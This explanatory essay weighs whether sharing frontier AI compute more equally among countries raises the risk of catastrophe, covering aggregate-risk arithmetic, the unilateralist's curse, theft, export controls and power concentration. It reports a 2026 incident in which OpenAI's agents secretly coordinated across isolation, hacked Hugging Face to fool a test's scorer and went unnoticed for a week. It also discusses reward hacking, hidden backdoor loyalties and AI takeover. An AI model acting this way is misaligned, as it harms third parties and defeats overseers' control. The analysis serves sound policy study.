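# Does Sharing Frontier AI Compute More Equally Raise the Risk of Catastrophe?

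## Why a unit of compute is not like a tonne of carbon

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Specialised chips in data centres supply it, and analysts measure it in chips or arithmetic operations. Because chips differ in performance, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia processor. According to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, the world had 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and the total had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the hardware, estimated in October 2026 on its *AI chips* page that new capacity doubles every nine months.

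Developers use compute to train models and to run them for users. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) explains that the cost of running a model grows with the number of users, while training is a large fixed cost that stays the same whether the model serves one country or a hundred. It projects that the leading training run would cost $0.5 billion in 2025 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the price of the leading cluster of chips would rise from $3 billion to $20.6 billion over the same period. Frontier compute means enough compute, held by one developer, to train the most capable systems of the day. A frontier developer is a company, state or joint project that can train such systems and decides for itself how safely to do so.

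The catastrophes at issue are harms on a global scale. An AI system might act against its developer's intentions when nobody can stop it (loss of control). Someone might misuse a system to carry out an attack, for instance with an engineered virus. States might go to war over AI or with its help, and a small group might use it to seize power permanently. Estimates of how likely these outcomes are remain uncertain. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or intangible harm of similar weight. A single hurricane can cost $100 billion, so the result is weaker evidence of a coming global disaster than it first appears.

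A frontier training run needs so many chips under one developer's control that governments can count and restrict compute. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested official approval in advance and reports on data-centre use. Under this proposal, an International AI Agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate would monitor and harmonise national rules. Any limit on compute raises the question of who may use the amount still allowed.

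Climate policy offers a ready model for sharing out a limited total. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so warming depends on how much the world emits and hardly at all on where. Carbon is fungible in the sense that one tonne can stand in for any other. The economist Scott Barrett argued in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that only the total reduction counts, wherever countries make it. If country *i* emits *eᵢ*, the harm is a function of the sum *E* = *e₁* + *e₂* + … + *eₙ*. Suppose a treaty caps *E* at 100 tonnes and gives country A permits for 80 and country B permits for 20. If A gives 30 of its permits to B, each may emit 50, but *E* is still 100 and the harm is the same. The transfer only makes B richer and A poorer, because permits are worth money.

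Governments can therefore settle safety and fairness separately. They set the cap by how much warming they will accept, then argue over whether to divide the permits by population, past emissions or need. The way they divide the permits does not change how much warming the cap allows. Barrett describes a complication in real treaties called trade leakage, in which polluting industry shifts from countries that cut their emissions to countries that do not. But leakage does its damage by raising total emissions, so warming still depends on the total rather than on who emits.

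Compute differs from carbon in two ways. A tonne of carbon does about the same damage however much its emitter releases, but the danger of a chip depends on how many others the same developer can combine it with. Barrett distinguishes continuous goods, which come in any amount, from lumpy ones, such as the knowledge of how to make a vaccine. A frontier model is closer to the lumpy kind, because if a thousand laboratories each have a thousandth of the compute needed to train one, none of them can train it alone. The danger of compute also depends on who holds it. Fuel warms the air in the same way whoever burns it, but an AI developer chooses how thoroughly to test a system, how well to guard it against theft and whom to let use it.

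### Sums and weakest links

Economists describe this difference by how individual contributions to a public good combine. A public good is a benefit that nobody can be excluded from and that one person's use does not reduce for others. The standard theory took the amount available to be the sum of what each person contributes. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Jack Hirshleifer, 1983) added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount available is the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it is the largest, because a single success serves everybody. Barrett applied these rules to states. Cutting greenhouse gases depends on the sum of all countries' cuts. Eradicating a disease follows the weakest-link rule, since a virus that survives in one country has not been eradicated. The polio vaccine was a best shot,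 because American researchers developed it and the whole world uses it.

How much a small country matters depends heavily on which of these rules applies. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, observed that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to affect the climate much, so other countries can act without them. Eradicating polio, by contrast, requires the cooperation of every country that has it.

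Loss of control and misuse look most like weakest-link hazards. Barrett classed defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link problem because a pathogen released in any country endangers all the others. An AI system that could help an amateur make such a pathogen would be a danger everywhere, whichever developer let it out. The same is true of a system that escapes control, if it can do harm worldwide. Having nine careful developers would be little protection if a tenth were careless.

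AI safety only partly fits the weakest-link model. Under a strict weakest-link rule, a newcomer adds danger only if it takes less care than the least careful existing developer. But accidents are partly luck, so even a developer of average care adds another chance of failure. The relevant measure is therefore aggregate risk, the chance that at least one developer causes a catastrophe. Barrett expected countries that cannot rely on one another's prevention to spend more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines. Careful AI developers might likewise blunt an attack that a careless one made possible. Safety research is also partly a best-shot problem, since a method that one developer finds and publishes can help every developer that uses it.

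Hirshleifer concluded that people neglect a weakest-link good less than an ordinary one, because anyone who shirks removes the protection for everyone, including themselves. AI developers probably have weaker incentives. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains that a developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the competitive disadvantage itself, while the benefit goes to society at large. Public rules can also lapse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2023 American order that required companies building powerful AI to share safety details with the government, a requirement that disappeared in the next political transition. The weakest link can therefore get weaker even if no new developers enter the field.

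Some harms from AI do add up like carbon emissions. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on taxing AI, fear that automation will erode the wages from which governments draw most of their taxes, and so weaken the state's reasons to look after its citizens. Such effects depend on how much work AI does across the economy and depend little on which laboratory trained the model.

The risks of war and of a seizure of power follow none of Hirshleifer's rules, because they depend on how much compute each party holds relative to the others. A developer far ahead of everyone else is better placed to take power than one with several close rivals. Unlike transferring a carbon permit, moving compute from the largest holder to smaller ones could therefore make a takeover less likely while making an accident more likely, and it could raise or lower the chance of war.

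### Who holds AI compute now

In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They relied on Epoch AI's count of large chip clusters, which in May 2025 showed the same shares for the United States and China and marginal roles for Germany, Japan and France. That count probably missed most of the world's AI compute. The October 2025 totals that Abecassis and colleagues show for the United States, China and the rest of the G7 add up to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of Stanford HAI's figure of 17.1 million.

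A newer count uses customs records to follow the chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports, as of 27 October 2026, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The European Union and everyone else have the remaining 18% or so. The American share may be rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese press article on the same research, reports that the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. It also reports that China has about 18% of the chips by number, but that many of them are weaker models.

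The two counts measure different things, so the difference between 15% and 10% for China is not evidence of a decline. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure even less certain. Epoch AI estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. Its middle estimate was 660,000, roughly a third of all the compute in the country.

National shares of compute are also a poor guide to who can train a frontier model. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, up from 63% in early 2024. Yet most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, and in 2026 much of the world's compute was not going to the top developers. Training is more concentrated than ownership. In a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, which draws on Epoch AI's database of notable models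 up to August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models. Irwin and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI on the American side and DeepSeek and Alibaba on the Chinese side, with Mistral in France and G42 in the United Arab Emirates in a second tier.

Almost every other country would therefore be a latecomer, meaning it would have no frontier developer of its own when limits on AI are set. According to *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), the gap between nations that develop frontier AI and nations that mostly use what others have built already complicates cooperation on safety.

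### Four meanings of equitable distribution

United Nations experts warned in July 2026 that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, according to Euronews' *Window to control AI is closing and it could widen inequality* (2026). People who respond by asking for a more equitable distribution of compute may mean any of four things.

The mildest form of sharing provides modest compute for ordinary uses, such as running a diagnostic model in a hospital or training a small model at a university. The compute needed grows with the number of users, and providing it is a little like extending an electricity grid. It does not enable any country to train a frontier system.

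Equal national shares of frontier compute would be a far stronger demand. India would get far more than Luxembourg if shares were equal per person, but the same amount if they were equal per state. Split evenly among the 193 members of the United Nations, the 17.1 million H100-equivalents would come to about 89,000 each, between three and four times the number of processors in Jupiter, a German public supercomputer. Whether that would make a country a frontier developer depends on how much compute a frontier training run needs at a minimum, which keeps rising.

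Countries could also pool their shares of compute in one jointly governed project, which would add a single frontier developer rather than the several that separate national shares might add. Abecassis and colleagues propose this for mid-sized economies and cite the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Barrett had earlier used CERN as an example of a facility so expensive that it would probably not be worthwhile for any one country to build alone.

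Finally, countries could leave the chips where they are and share the proceeds. Irwin and colleagues favour a token tax, a surcharge on the units of text by which AI companies bill their customers. A 10% tax would raise ten cents per dollar billed, and the money would go to the government of the country where people use the model, even if the data centre is on another continent. This is a form of benefit sharing, the general term for giving other countries AI resources, access to AI systems or money earned from AI. Under a restricted frontier, other countries would be offered the access and the money but not the frontier compute.

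Money is most like a carbon permit because it can change hands without creating a frontier developer. Sharing access to a powerful system is riskier because a user might misuse it, but the developer can still monitor that use or cut it off. Equal national shares of compute and pooled projects may bring fairness into conflict with safety.

Some hold that sharing frontier compute more equally among countries would raise the aggregate risk of catastrophe, because every additional frontier developer is one more that can fail or cut corners. Others think concentration is the greater danger, because it could leave so few people in control of the most capable AI that nobody can check them. A third group argues that latecomer countries have a claim to capability of their own, and that safety does not justify making today's ranking permanent. A fourth would limit frontier training to a few developers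 under strict control and share access and income widely, hoping to address both the fear of accidents and the complaint of unfairness.

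## The case that more frontier developers mean more risk

The argument for limiting the number of frontier developers holds even if they all mean well. Developers make mistakes, they judge dangers differently, and thieves can steal from them. Governments also find it harder to reach and enforce an agreement that covers more developers. These problems can grow with the number of developers even if the world's total compute stays the same.

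### Independent chances of error

Suppose that each frontier developer has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over the next few years. This figure is only illustrative, since nobody has measured the true one. If the risks are independent, meaning that one developer's failure doesn't change the chance of another's, the probability that *n* developers all avoid causing a catastrophe is 0.98ⁿ. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 2% for one developer, 5.9% for three, 18.3% for ten and 50.7% for 35.

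A careless newcomer adds much more risk than an average one. If a developer with a 10% risk joins three that have 2% each, aggregate risk rises from 5.9% to 15.3%, slightly more than if five developers with 2% each had joined instead. Risk also accumulates as developers build new generations of models. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that a catastrophe could come at several stages of AI development, including long after the first system that matches the best human experts. If each developer's risk is 2% per generation, aggregate risk over five generations reaches 26% for three developers and 64% for ten.

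These totals depend heavily on the assumption of independence, as the following figures for aggregate risk show.

| Assumption | One developer | Three developers | Ten developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer has an independent 2% risk | 2.0% | 5.9% | 18.3% |
| About half of each developer's risk comes from a flaw common to all | 2.0% | 4.0% | 10.6% |
| All the risk comes from a flaw common to all | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
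| Risks are independent but fall in proportion to each developer's share of compute | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Developers might all share a flaw, such as a training method that gives their models the same dangerous goal. In that case, either all the developers fail or none does, so the number of developers makes no difference.

If each developer's risk fell in proportion to its share of compute, the combined risk would depend almost entirely on total compute, much as warming depends on total carbon emissions. Ten developers with a tenth of the compute each would have a 0.2% risk each and a combined risk of 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or 1.98%, which is almost the same as the 2% risk from one developer with all of it. But training a frontier model takes a minimum amount of compute. If a tenth is enough, each of the ten developers may be nearly as dangerous as a single developer with all of it. If a tenth is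 too little, none of them should count towards *n*, the number of frontier developers.

New entrants could also raise the 2% itself by intensifying the race, since a developer that fears losing has a reason to spend less time on safety.

This reasoning applies to only some kinds of catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five: a takeover by AI with goals of its own, deliberate misuse, a war to stop a rival from getting AI first, a cascade of smaller disruptions, and a gradual handover of power to AI systems. A takeover or misuse can start with a single developer's model, but the number of developers is a poor predictor of war, cascading disruptions, or a gradual handover of power.

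### The unilateralist's curse

Danger remains even when nearly all developers decide to hold back, because one may still go ahead. In an example from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits exceed the costs and acts alone. The average global temperature drops by almost one degree. Every nation wanted what was best for the world, but the outcome depended on the most optimistic judgement. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse.

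The idea comes from the study of auctions. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that whoever wins an auction may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less. In the same way, a party that acts when everyone else has declined to has probably overestimated the benefits most.

In the mathematical model, *N* parties each estimate the value of an action whose true value is *V*. Each estimate equals *V* plus a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a party acts if its own estimate is positive. If *V* is −1, the action is harmful, and a single party will wrongly act about 16% of the time, because about 16% of errors are larger than +1. The chance that at least one of *N* parties acts is 1 − 0.84ᴺ, which is about 50% with four parties and 97% with twenty, as in the geoengineering example. As more parties join,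 the average estimate gets more accurate, but the highest estimate, which determines whether anyone acts, tends to move further above *V*.

An AI developer makes this kind of judgement whenever it decides whether a new system is safe enough to train further or release. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect even responsible developers to disagree about what is safe, so that the least cautious may decide for everyone. They cite a 2020 survey by McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Seth Baum, who found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards artificial general intelligence (AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as people). Some of the people behind them dismissed safety concerns. Nearly all frontier training still happens in the United States and China, so lack of compute has probably kept most of these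 projects from reaching the frontier. A more equal division of compute would remove that obstacle for some of them.

People can correct for the curse if they know about it. Each party can ask what it should believe if all the others had considered the same question and decided not to act. In one version of the model, a party should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two parties, and above 1 when there are four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the common belief that the curse affects all kinds of agents. But Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can do this reasoning. AI developers, who compete for profit, also have less reason to try than the altruists in the model.

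A veto lets one cautious party stop a harmful action. Suppose four parties must all consent before any may act. With *V* at −1, the harmful action goes ahead only if all four overestimate its value enough to consent, which happens about 0.06% of the time. But a veto can also block good actions. With *V* at +1, at least one of the four wrongly refuses about 50% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the same curse in reverse, and give the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as an example. Developers can usually correct a mistaken delay more easily than a mistaken release, which favours giving cautious parties a veto. Countries that pool their compute in one project could give each member a veto, whereas countries running separate projects could each go ahead without the others' consent.

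History gives the theory mixed support. In 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. On the other side, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most officials with the same access would presumably have objected. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is not at all clear that people would have done better by always deferring to the group. But they add that successful rebels may simply be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that people may have deferred too much to authority in the past. The online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses their admission to argue against them. Humanity survived all of these cases and could learn from the bad ones, but it might not survive a mistake with an AI system that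 escapes control.

### Theft and misuse

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Because the victim keeps the original, a theft creates a second holder, who has avoided the cost of training. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warn that such theft would let more parties compete at the frontier. They expect that if governments leave AI companies largely alone, the companies will build advanced systems before they can protect them from foreign states, and that American adversaries will steal those systems.

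Theft is another weakest-link hazard, because thieves can choose where to break in. A developer in a latecomer country might be an easier target if it has less money and experience for defence. But a single project with the world's only frontier model would be a more valuable target, and foreign intelligence services would try harder to get in. Cutting the number of developers from ten to one would therefore reduce the risk of theft by less than nine-tenths. Barnett and Scher reason from the motives and abilities of states rather than from a count of actual thefts, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

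The same weakness affects efforts to prevent misuse. A developer that sells access to its model can turn away a customer who seems to want help with a biological weapon, but the customer can then try a developer with laxer rules. If one developer publishes its model's weights, it cannot take them back, and other developers' safeguards on similar models no longer protect anyone. Barnett and Scher expect that, on current trends, developers will openly release highly capable models. They add that spreading a model can be dangerous even if it is of no direct use in an attack, because it may help its new holders do AI research and reach the frontier themselves.

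### Agreements among more parties

Barnett and Scher want governments to build what they call an Off Switch, the legal, technical and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work worldwide if they decide it is necessary. A halt works only if everyone capable of frontier development observes it. They argue that the spread of AI systems that can assist with research would make a coordinated pause harder, because more parties could continue the work.

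If each developer independently has a 95% chance of keeping to an agreement, the chance that all of them do is 86% with three developers and 60% with ten. Checking compliance also takes more work. If developers check each other, three developers form three pairs, while ten form 45. An international inspectorate would simplify this because each developer would have to trust only the inspectors, but they would still have to monitor ten developers' data centres.

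Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could verify such an agreement or whether states would accept the monitoring it required. They add that better algorithms will probably eventually allow developers to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, on widely available hardware. Restricting who gets frontier compute may therefore delay new developers rather than prevent them. A delay could still be valuable if governments used it to reach an agreement while few parties had to sign.

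### Developers that fail together

The simplest objection to the arithmetic is that developers are too similar to fail independently. They use similar training methods, so a weakness in one method may affect all of them. Reinforcement learning, for example, rewards a model for doing what its trainers want, but Rendall and colleagues note that capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Their evidence includes investigations of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Any developer that trains models this way could end up with models that break rules to get reward. But whether those models can get into another company's computers also depends on how well their own developer has confined them. Because such an accident has both a cause that developers share and one specific to a single developer, the true aggregate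 risk probably lies between the two extremes in the table.

The part of the risk common to all developers may be large. Barnett and Scher believe that researchers have almost no understanding of how frontier systems work or what goals they form in training, and they regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon. If they are right, the number of developers matters less than the arithmetic suggests, even if failures are independent. If each developer carries a 90% risk, the total risk is 90% with one developer and at most 99.9% with three. On this view, the main reason to limit the number of developers is that a small group is easier to stop.

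Correlated accidents don't weaken that reason. They also don't weaken the argument from theft, because a thief needs only one poorly guarded model, even if all the models share the same flaws. Correlated judgement does weaken the unilateralist's curse, since developers that rely on the same safety tests will more often agree on whether to go ahead. But if the tests are wrong, the developers will all make the same mistake and nobody will object.

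### Developers that find flaws and build defences

More developers might also make one another safer by testing each other's models, publishing better methods and noticing dangers that others had missed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, acknowledge a related argument for it, that researchers may learn how to control advanced systems mainly by studying them. The systems may also become able to do some of the research themselves. A country with its own frontier developer would have such systems to work with.

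By the same arithmetic, ten independent developers would be as safe in total as three with a 2% risk each only if each of the ten cut its risk to 0.6%. For the ten to be as safe as one such developer, each would have to reach 0.2%. Even to match three developers, then, the seven newcomers would need to discover enough to lower the risk at all ten from 2% to 0.6%. That is possible if one of them finds a method that solves most of the problem, but it is a lot to expect from ordinary competition. Researchers could also do much of this work without adding a frontier developer, if the existing developers gave them enough access to their models.

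This objection is hard to combine with the previous one. If developers are so alike that they share the same flaws, a newcomer will probably overlook what the others have overlooked. A newcomer different enough to see their mistakes will probably make different mistakes of its own, which brings the risks closer to being independent.

Extra developers might also build defences against AI that someone else has misused or lost control of. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about this approach, which its supporters call defensive acceleration, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to attack with than to defend against. Rendall and colleagues are more open to it but think more research is needed on whether anyone can shift the balance towards defenders. The answer may differ by threat, since a software company can release a fix within hours, whereas a new vaccine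 has to go through trials and reach billions of people. A country that wants to defend itself also needs access to powerful AI, but it could have that without training its own frontier model.

### American export rules

The United States briefly adopted a policy that resembled this position. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The framework sorted countries into three tiers for exports of advanced AI chips and model weights (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Eighteen allies kept essentially unrestricted access to American chips. The rule capped exports to about 120 other countries and banned exports to stated adversaries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Digital Policy Alert, *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial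 Intelligence Diffusion Export*, 2025).

The framework also addressed theft by setting security requirements for storing advanced chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, observes that officials would have decided who could buy the chips, where buyers could install them and how AI capabilities could spread. One critic, in The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), read the measures as an attempt to deny frontier AI to every country except the United States and selected allies, and thought the attempt would very probably fail and might achieve the opposite. The government had commercial aims too, hoping that businesses around the world would adopt American standards.

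The caps were never properly tested. BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources* (2025) gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of the rule, but in May 2025, as that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework and would replace it. Formal repeal came eighteen months later, with an interim rule in force since 19 November 2026 that removes most of the framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

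The new rule sets no general country caps. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, where officials fear that buyers will divert them, but the rule exempts qualifying companies with American headquarters. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) emphasises closer scrutiny of sales to data centres that rent out computing power. Exporters need a licence if they know that such a centre, anywhere in the world, will provide a significant amount of compute to companies from China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to roughly 760 H100 processors and far too little to train a frontier model.

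The rule closes a gap in export controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that since 2009 the bureau had not treated cloud computing as an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent, in a third country, chips that it could not legally import. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent such workarounds.

American policy is now better suited to staying ahead of China than to limiting the number of frontier developers. It has not been consistent even about China, since the government has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips there under certain conditions. Export controls also don't limit the number of developers at home. If each of the four leading American developers had a 2% risk of causing a catastrophe, their combined risk would be 7.8%, so someone concerned only with the number of possible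 failures would want to limit them too. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators within the United States.

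## The case that concentrating frontier compute is the greater danger

A lone frontier developer would have no rival to race and only one set of model weights to guard, but it would also have no equal able to stop it from abusing its position. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) argues that fear of runaway machines has distracted people from the older political problem of who controls the people in control. Carvalho thinks a tyranny armed with AI may not be much better than losing control of the AI.

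Safety policy itself could cause this concentration. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people develop biological weapons, but objects that a few private companies are gaining control over who may work at the frontier in the name of safety.

### How one project could gain too much power

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, examines what would happen if the United States merged the West's developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI) into one project, or closed all but the leader. China would still have its own developers, so AGI development would be less concentrated than in a world with a single frontier developer.

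Competitors make good watchdogs because they understand the technology and gain from exposing one another's misconduct. Merging the West's frontier projects would eliminate these rivals there and put all their compute and staff in one project. Government inspectors could still examine that project, but they would have fewer independent experts to consult.

Without those experts, the project could more easily hide a secret loyalty in its AI systems, making them favour its developers or some small group without anyone else knowing. Such a system might give millions of users advice that subtly serves the group, or contain a backdoor that lets the group take control of it later. Forethought thinks a single project could probably install secret loyalties more easily, but adds that fierce competition might give chief executives an excuse to skip the checks that would catch such loyalties.

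Outsiders would also get worse access to AI under a monopoly. Rival companies have to sell good systems soon and at low prices, or they lose customers. When the essay appeared on LessWrong as *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a reader objected that a monopolist would still want to sell its best system because it could charge a high price. The essay's defenders replied that the monopolist could charge high prices for weaker models and keep the best one to strengthen its own position.

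A single project would probably grow closer to its government too. A government has limited attention and the United States has only one president, so officials can involve themselves more deeply in one project than in five. The project would gain the state's resources, and two institutions that might have restrained each other would become less independent. This could happen even without a formal merger. In Carvalho's scenario, governments competing with foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, the companies use that advantage to buy firms in industries such as energy and logistics, and officials then draw them into the security state. The resulting conglomerates could punish a country or a company by cutting off its access to AI. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but extreme, and recommends competition policy as one of the main defences.

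All of this would make a coup easier, because the plotters would have systems that nobody else in the West could match and would need to capture fewer centres of power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how they might keep power for good. Whoever governs the first AGI project decides whom its systems obey. If those systems quickly improve themselves into superintelligence, the project might be able to build an army, disarm other states and stop anyone else from catching up, which would in effect make it a world government. The note calls this speculative, since nobody knows how fast AI would improve or how much the project would still depend on outsiders. A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government starts with far more force and can take it over. A government project faces no stronger power at home, although other countries might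 threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips.

Carvalho, like Irwin and colleagues, fears that automation will give the powerful less reason to look after everyone else, and more competition would do little to prevent that.

### A tentative verdict

Forethought's best guess is that centralising Western AI development is "probably net bad, because of risks from power concentration", though it calls this guess "very uncertain". It also thinks that whether development is centralised matters less than how well either arrangement is run.

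The guess depends on a belief that centralising would add little safety. China would probably respond by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal the project's weights, while regulation could curb much of the racing between Western companies. The essay also puts the chance of disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many of its authors' colleagues do. A reader on LessWrong replied that it matters which humans hold power only if humans stay in control. The authors answered that even someone much more worried about an AI takeover should hesitate to centralise, because doing so could intensify the race with China and because some dictatorships might be worse than extinction.

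The essay covers only Western projects, so it has little on sharing compute among countries. According to a footnote, if Western developers were spread over several countries, merging them would bring larger benefits, because governments find it harder to regulate a race across borders. It would also do more harm, because it would concentrate power that had been more widely dispersed. By the same reasoning, giving more countries frontier compute would make a race harder to regulate but would also disperse power more widely.

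### The One Ring

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, objects to such power even when it is held by people with good intentions. The ring in the title, from J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, gives its owner the power to dominate the world and corrupts those who try to use it for good. Cotton-Barratt argues that a project able to take over the world would be acting illegitimately because it would abruptly disempower every other country, organisation and person. Many of them might be happy with the result, but they would depend on the project's goodwill, as a slave depends on a kind master's. The comparison comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who understands freedom as the absence of domination.

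Cotton-Barratt also explains why power corrupts. Most people have some good aims and some selfish ones. Approval, criticism and punishment from others push them towards the good ones. Someone powerful enough can ignore those pressures, and their subordinates stop telling them bad news. Power also tends to go to people who are willing to behave badly to get it.

A large coalition of countries would be better than one company or one state, but it might still lack legitimacy without the support of ordinary citizens. That support would be hard to win if AI were advancing very fast. Cotton-Barratt wrote the post as a deliberately one-sided account of the dangers and acknowledges that a single project might still be the best option. Someone who expects uncontrolled AI to kill everyone could accept the whole argument and still prefer one project.

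### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

If frontier compute were restricted to a few rich developers, safety would depend on those developers being careful. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is evidence against assuming that they will be. It happened while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and that about 700 of those joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer.

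OpenAI did not notice the attack at the time. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face, which noticed it first, disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected its data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later. One of the best-funded developers in the world had therefore lost track of its own systems for a week.

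That favours outside scrutiny, but the outsiders did not have to be rival frontier developers. Hugging Face hosts other people's models, and the investigators came from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. The investigators did depend on the goodwill of OpenAI, which invited them in, set the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. They wrote that, except where they said so, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that, while drafting, they had kept in mind that their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. A developer with no competitors would have less reason to protect its reputation, and so less reason to let investigators in unless the law required it.

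The break-in also supports the case for fewer developers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had described similar incidents and that METR had documented dozens more at all the major AI companies. If even leading companies have such accidents, a new frontier developer will probably have them too.

The debate on LessWrong was about whether one bad developer does more harm than one good developer can prevent. A critic of the essay argued that each extra project adds another chance of disaster. A defender replied that one responsible laboratory might find a way to control advanced AI, or demonstrate a danger so clearly that the others had to act. The defender would rather have five projects, two of which had solved the problem, than one project with a two-in-five chance of having solved it. That preference makes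 sense only if two safe projects can protect the world from three unsafe ones. The defender thought this likely for the next few years but conceded that it could reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

### Checks on a single project

Supporters of a single project can answer that its founders could limit its power from the start. Forethought says the law could forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in media companies, require it to disclose what its systems can do, and let many other companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. A more detailed version in the LessWrong discussion would limit the project to carrying out the first and most expensive stage of training and testing for catastrophic dangers. More than five companies would then turn the resulting model into products. Western companies would not race to increase the compute used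 for the first stage, because only the project could do so, and the project could not charge the public monopoly prices.

The weakness of such limits is that they are policies, which the people in charge can change. A company that raises its prices or hides a flaw may lose customers to a rival whatever its managers intend, whereas a project with no rivals can break its promises and survive. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, warns that power-hungry officials might remove safeguards they found inconvenient. A government can also end competition by merging companies or taking them over, but that is probably slower and more visible than ignoring a rule inside a single project.

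Several governments could share control of a single frontier developer. *AGI and World Government* argues that this would considerably reduce the risk of autocracy, because the other members could oppose any member that became more authoritarian. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for such a project. Shared control would preserve some of the checks that rival developers provide, as long as the members had real control and no country could seize the data centres on its territory.

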